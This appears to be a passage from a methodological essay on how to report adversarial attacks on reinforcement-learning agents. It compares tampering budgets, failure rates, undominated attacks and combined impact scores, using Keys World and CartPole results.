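A simpler option is to compare the attacks' failure rates at the same tampering budget. In Keys World, at a budget of 20%, the sparing attack has the highest failure rate at 66.40%, compared with 31.80% for hallucination noise and 20.30% for blinding noise. At a budget of 50%, hallucination noise has the highest rate at 80.90%. At 64%, the attack that hides every occurrence also fits within the budget, and its failure rate is 100%.

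Results for one attack budget are rarely enough, as an earlier experiment on CartPole shows. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, tested three agents trained with different methods. For each agent, they trained an attacker that could force the agent to take its worst action at any step. With ten forced actions allowed per episode, the agents looked almost equally fragile, since each lost about 490 of its 500 points after seven to nine forced actions. With five allowed, they lost 462.5, 268.2 and 224 points.

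The attacker could exceed its budget of five alterations, however. The reward rule that Behzadan and Hsu published deducts one point for each of the first five alterations and five points for each one after that. An attacker that made eight alterations would lose 20 points and could gain about 490, so a well-trained attacker ought to exceed the budget. The measured losses may therefore partly reflect when the training stopped. Blocking alterations after the fifth would avoid this problem.

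A budget is also easier to enforce as a number of alterations than as a percentage, because the attacker doesn't know how long the episode will last. The Keys World comparison above uses average rates measured afterwards, so individual episodes may have gone over the budget.

### The list of undominated attacks

The shortest display keeps only the attacks that no other attack dominates. For the ordinary Keys World agent, Nodari's results cover 29 different settings if the two identical forms of event-blinding count once. Only three remain:

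| Attack | Tampering rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% | 0.13% | 66.40% |
| Hallucination noise, 50% | 50% | 80.90% |
| Edge-blinding, every occurrence | 63.93% | 100.00% |

A report should give a separate list for each level of access, because the list depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can only delete labels, hallucination noise drops out and two attacks remain. If the attacker can't see the state of the reward machine, both edge-blinding attacks drop out, and the list grows to 11 distinct pairs of rates because many attacks they dominated return.

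Small differences can also remove an attack from the list. Two other edge-blinding rules caused the same number of failures as the sparing attack but altered 0.14% of labels instead of 0.13%. Keeping such near-ties or mentioning them in a note would be sensible.

### A report card for one agent

The card below covers three attacks on only one agent, the ordinary Keys World agent. In each attack, the attacker may only delete labels, and the agent has 500 steps to finish. Without an attack, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 episodes and took 65.0 steps on average.

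| | Random blinding, 1% | Edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% | Edge-blinding, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs to see | Labels | Labels and reward machine state | Labels and reward machine state |
| Tampering rate | 1% | 0.13% | 63.93% |
| Failed episodes | 8 of 1,000 | 664 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 95% interval for this agent's failure rate | 0.4% to 1.6% | 63% to 69% | 99.6% to 100% |
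| Average reward lost, out of 1 | 0.008 | 0.664 | 1.000 |
| Failures from random deletions at the same rate | 0.8% | About 0.1% (estimate) | Nearly 80% (estimate) |

The card lacks the number of altered labels because Nodari published only the averaged rate. The intervals also assume that the episodes were independent.

The sparing attack caused 83 times as many failures as random blinding with about an eighth of the tampering, so it dominates, and we don't need a score to compare these first two attacks. This assumes that the attacker can see the state of the reward machine, which the sparing attack requires.

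Random blinding therefore can't be the strongest of the three, which leaves the two edge-blinding attacks. Hiding every occurrence adds 33.6 percentage points of failures and 63.8 points of tampering over the sparing attack. The sparing attack is better if each point of tampering cancels out more than about 0.53 points of failures; otherwise, hiding every occurrence is better. The experiments can't settle how much failure a point of tampering should cancel out.

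### When a combined score is still useful

An automatic search needs a single number to decide what to try next. A combined score also makes sense when the attacker knows how to weigh detection against failures. Suppose an alarm goes off in 5% of episodes under the sparing attack and in 95% when the attacker hides every occurrence. Hiding every occurrence causes 0.336 more failures per episode but also 0.9 more alarms. It is the better attack only if the attacker loses less from an alarm than they gain from about 0.37 of a failed episode.

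The report should give the formula for the impact score, the weights, the reason for choosing them, and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. Researchers should fix the weights before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick weights that favour their own attack.

Guo and colleagues don't explain the weights in their utility or test others, but the published averages allow a rough check. On Atari, the deductions for run time and variability total 0.769 for WMAttack, 0.729 for the Claudini-style search and 0.703 for random sampling. Both deductions would have to be about ten times as large on Atari, and about five times as large on the control tasks, for either other method to match WMAttack's utility. WMAttack's lead therefore doesn't depend much on those two weights, although a search guided by different weights might have found different attacks.

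Of the two edge-blinding attacks on the report card, the sparing attack has the higher Impact Score for any α below 2.81.

### The case for one number

One objection is that readers want a single number. Cinà and colleagues make a similar argument when they criticise an earlier benchmark for leaving readers to compare curves by eye. They tested 102 attack implementations, too many to rank by looking at a plot.

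For a handful of attacks, a table of tampering and failure rates is nearly as short as a list of scores. The report card's central result takes six numbers instead of three. Readers who have both rates can calculate the Impact Score themselves, but the score alone isn't enough to work out the rates.

A long leaderboard could rank attacks by failure rate at a stated tampering budget. "66% failures with at most 1% of labels altered" is about as short as "Impact Score 0.81" and much easier to understand. Choosing 1% is also a judgement, but readers can see it and ask for results at a different budget.
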